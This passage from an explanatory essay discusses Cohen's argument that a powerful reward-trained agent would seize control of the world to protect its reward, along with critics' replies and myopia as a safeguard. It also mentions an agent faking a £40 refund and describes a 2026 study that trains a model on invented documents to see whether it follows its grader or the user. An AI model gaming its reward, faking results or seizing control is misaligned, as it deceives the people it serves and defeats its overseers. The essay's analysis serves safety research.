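The first four assumptions mostly concern whether the agent would try to intervene, and the last two concern whether it would succeed against people trying to stop it. Faking a £40 refund doesn't require anything like the last two.

In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen argues that a powerful agent of this kind would take over the world to protect its reward, and that this would kill everyone. He puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 39% or more, using estimates that he says lean towards optimism. Some critics accept that advanced agents may interfere with their rewards but say that the catastrophe follows only with further assumptions.

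Other critics doubt that agents trained with rewards end up wanting reward. In their view, training strengthens whatever habits led to high scores, and those habits might amount to wanting to win at chess or to help customers. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that keeps facing unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to test ideas about what produces points and then pursue whatever does. Once it learns that this works, it should consider the same strategy elsewhere.

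This is a good argument that a very capable agent has to understand where its reward comes from. It is a weaker argument that the agent will want the reward in every situation, since a teacher can know how to rig an exam without being tempted to.

The third assumption therefore matters most for today's models. These models learn from a vast amount of human writing before anyone rewards them, which could plausibly give them a strong preference for doing what people mean. Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to cheat in Vaid's experiments is consistent with this.

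But reinforcement learning may weaken that preference. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model pursues what it thinks its grader rewards. A model that adopts a code style it believes its grader likes may be doing so because it thinks the user likes that style too. The researchers therefore train the model on invented documents that make it believe the grader and the user want different things, then see which it follows.

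Most present agents also differ from the one in the argument because they get rewards only during training. A released model whose weights no longer change has no continuing reward to protect. Cohen and colleagues discuss a related safeguard called myopia, in which an agent cares only about its next reward and so has little reason to secure rewards years ahead. Myopia gets harder to maintain as people give agents longer jobs. An agent that ran the shop's refunds for a year, and kept learning from a score for the whole year's results, would be much closer to the one Cohen and colleagues describe.
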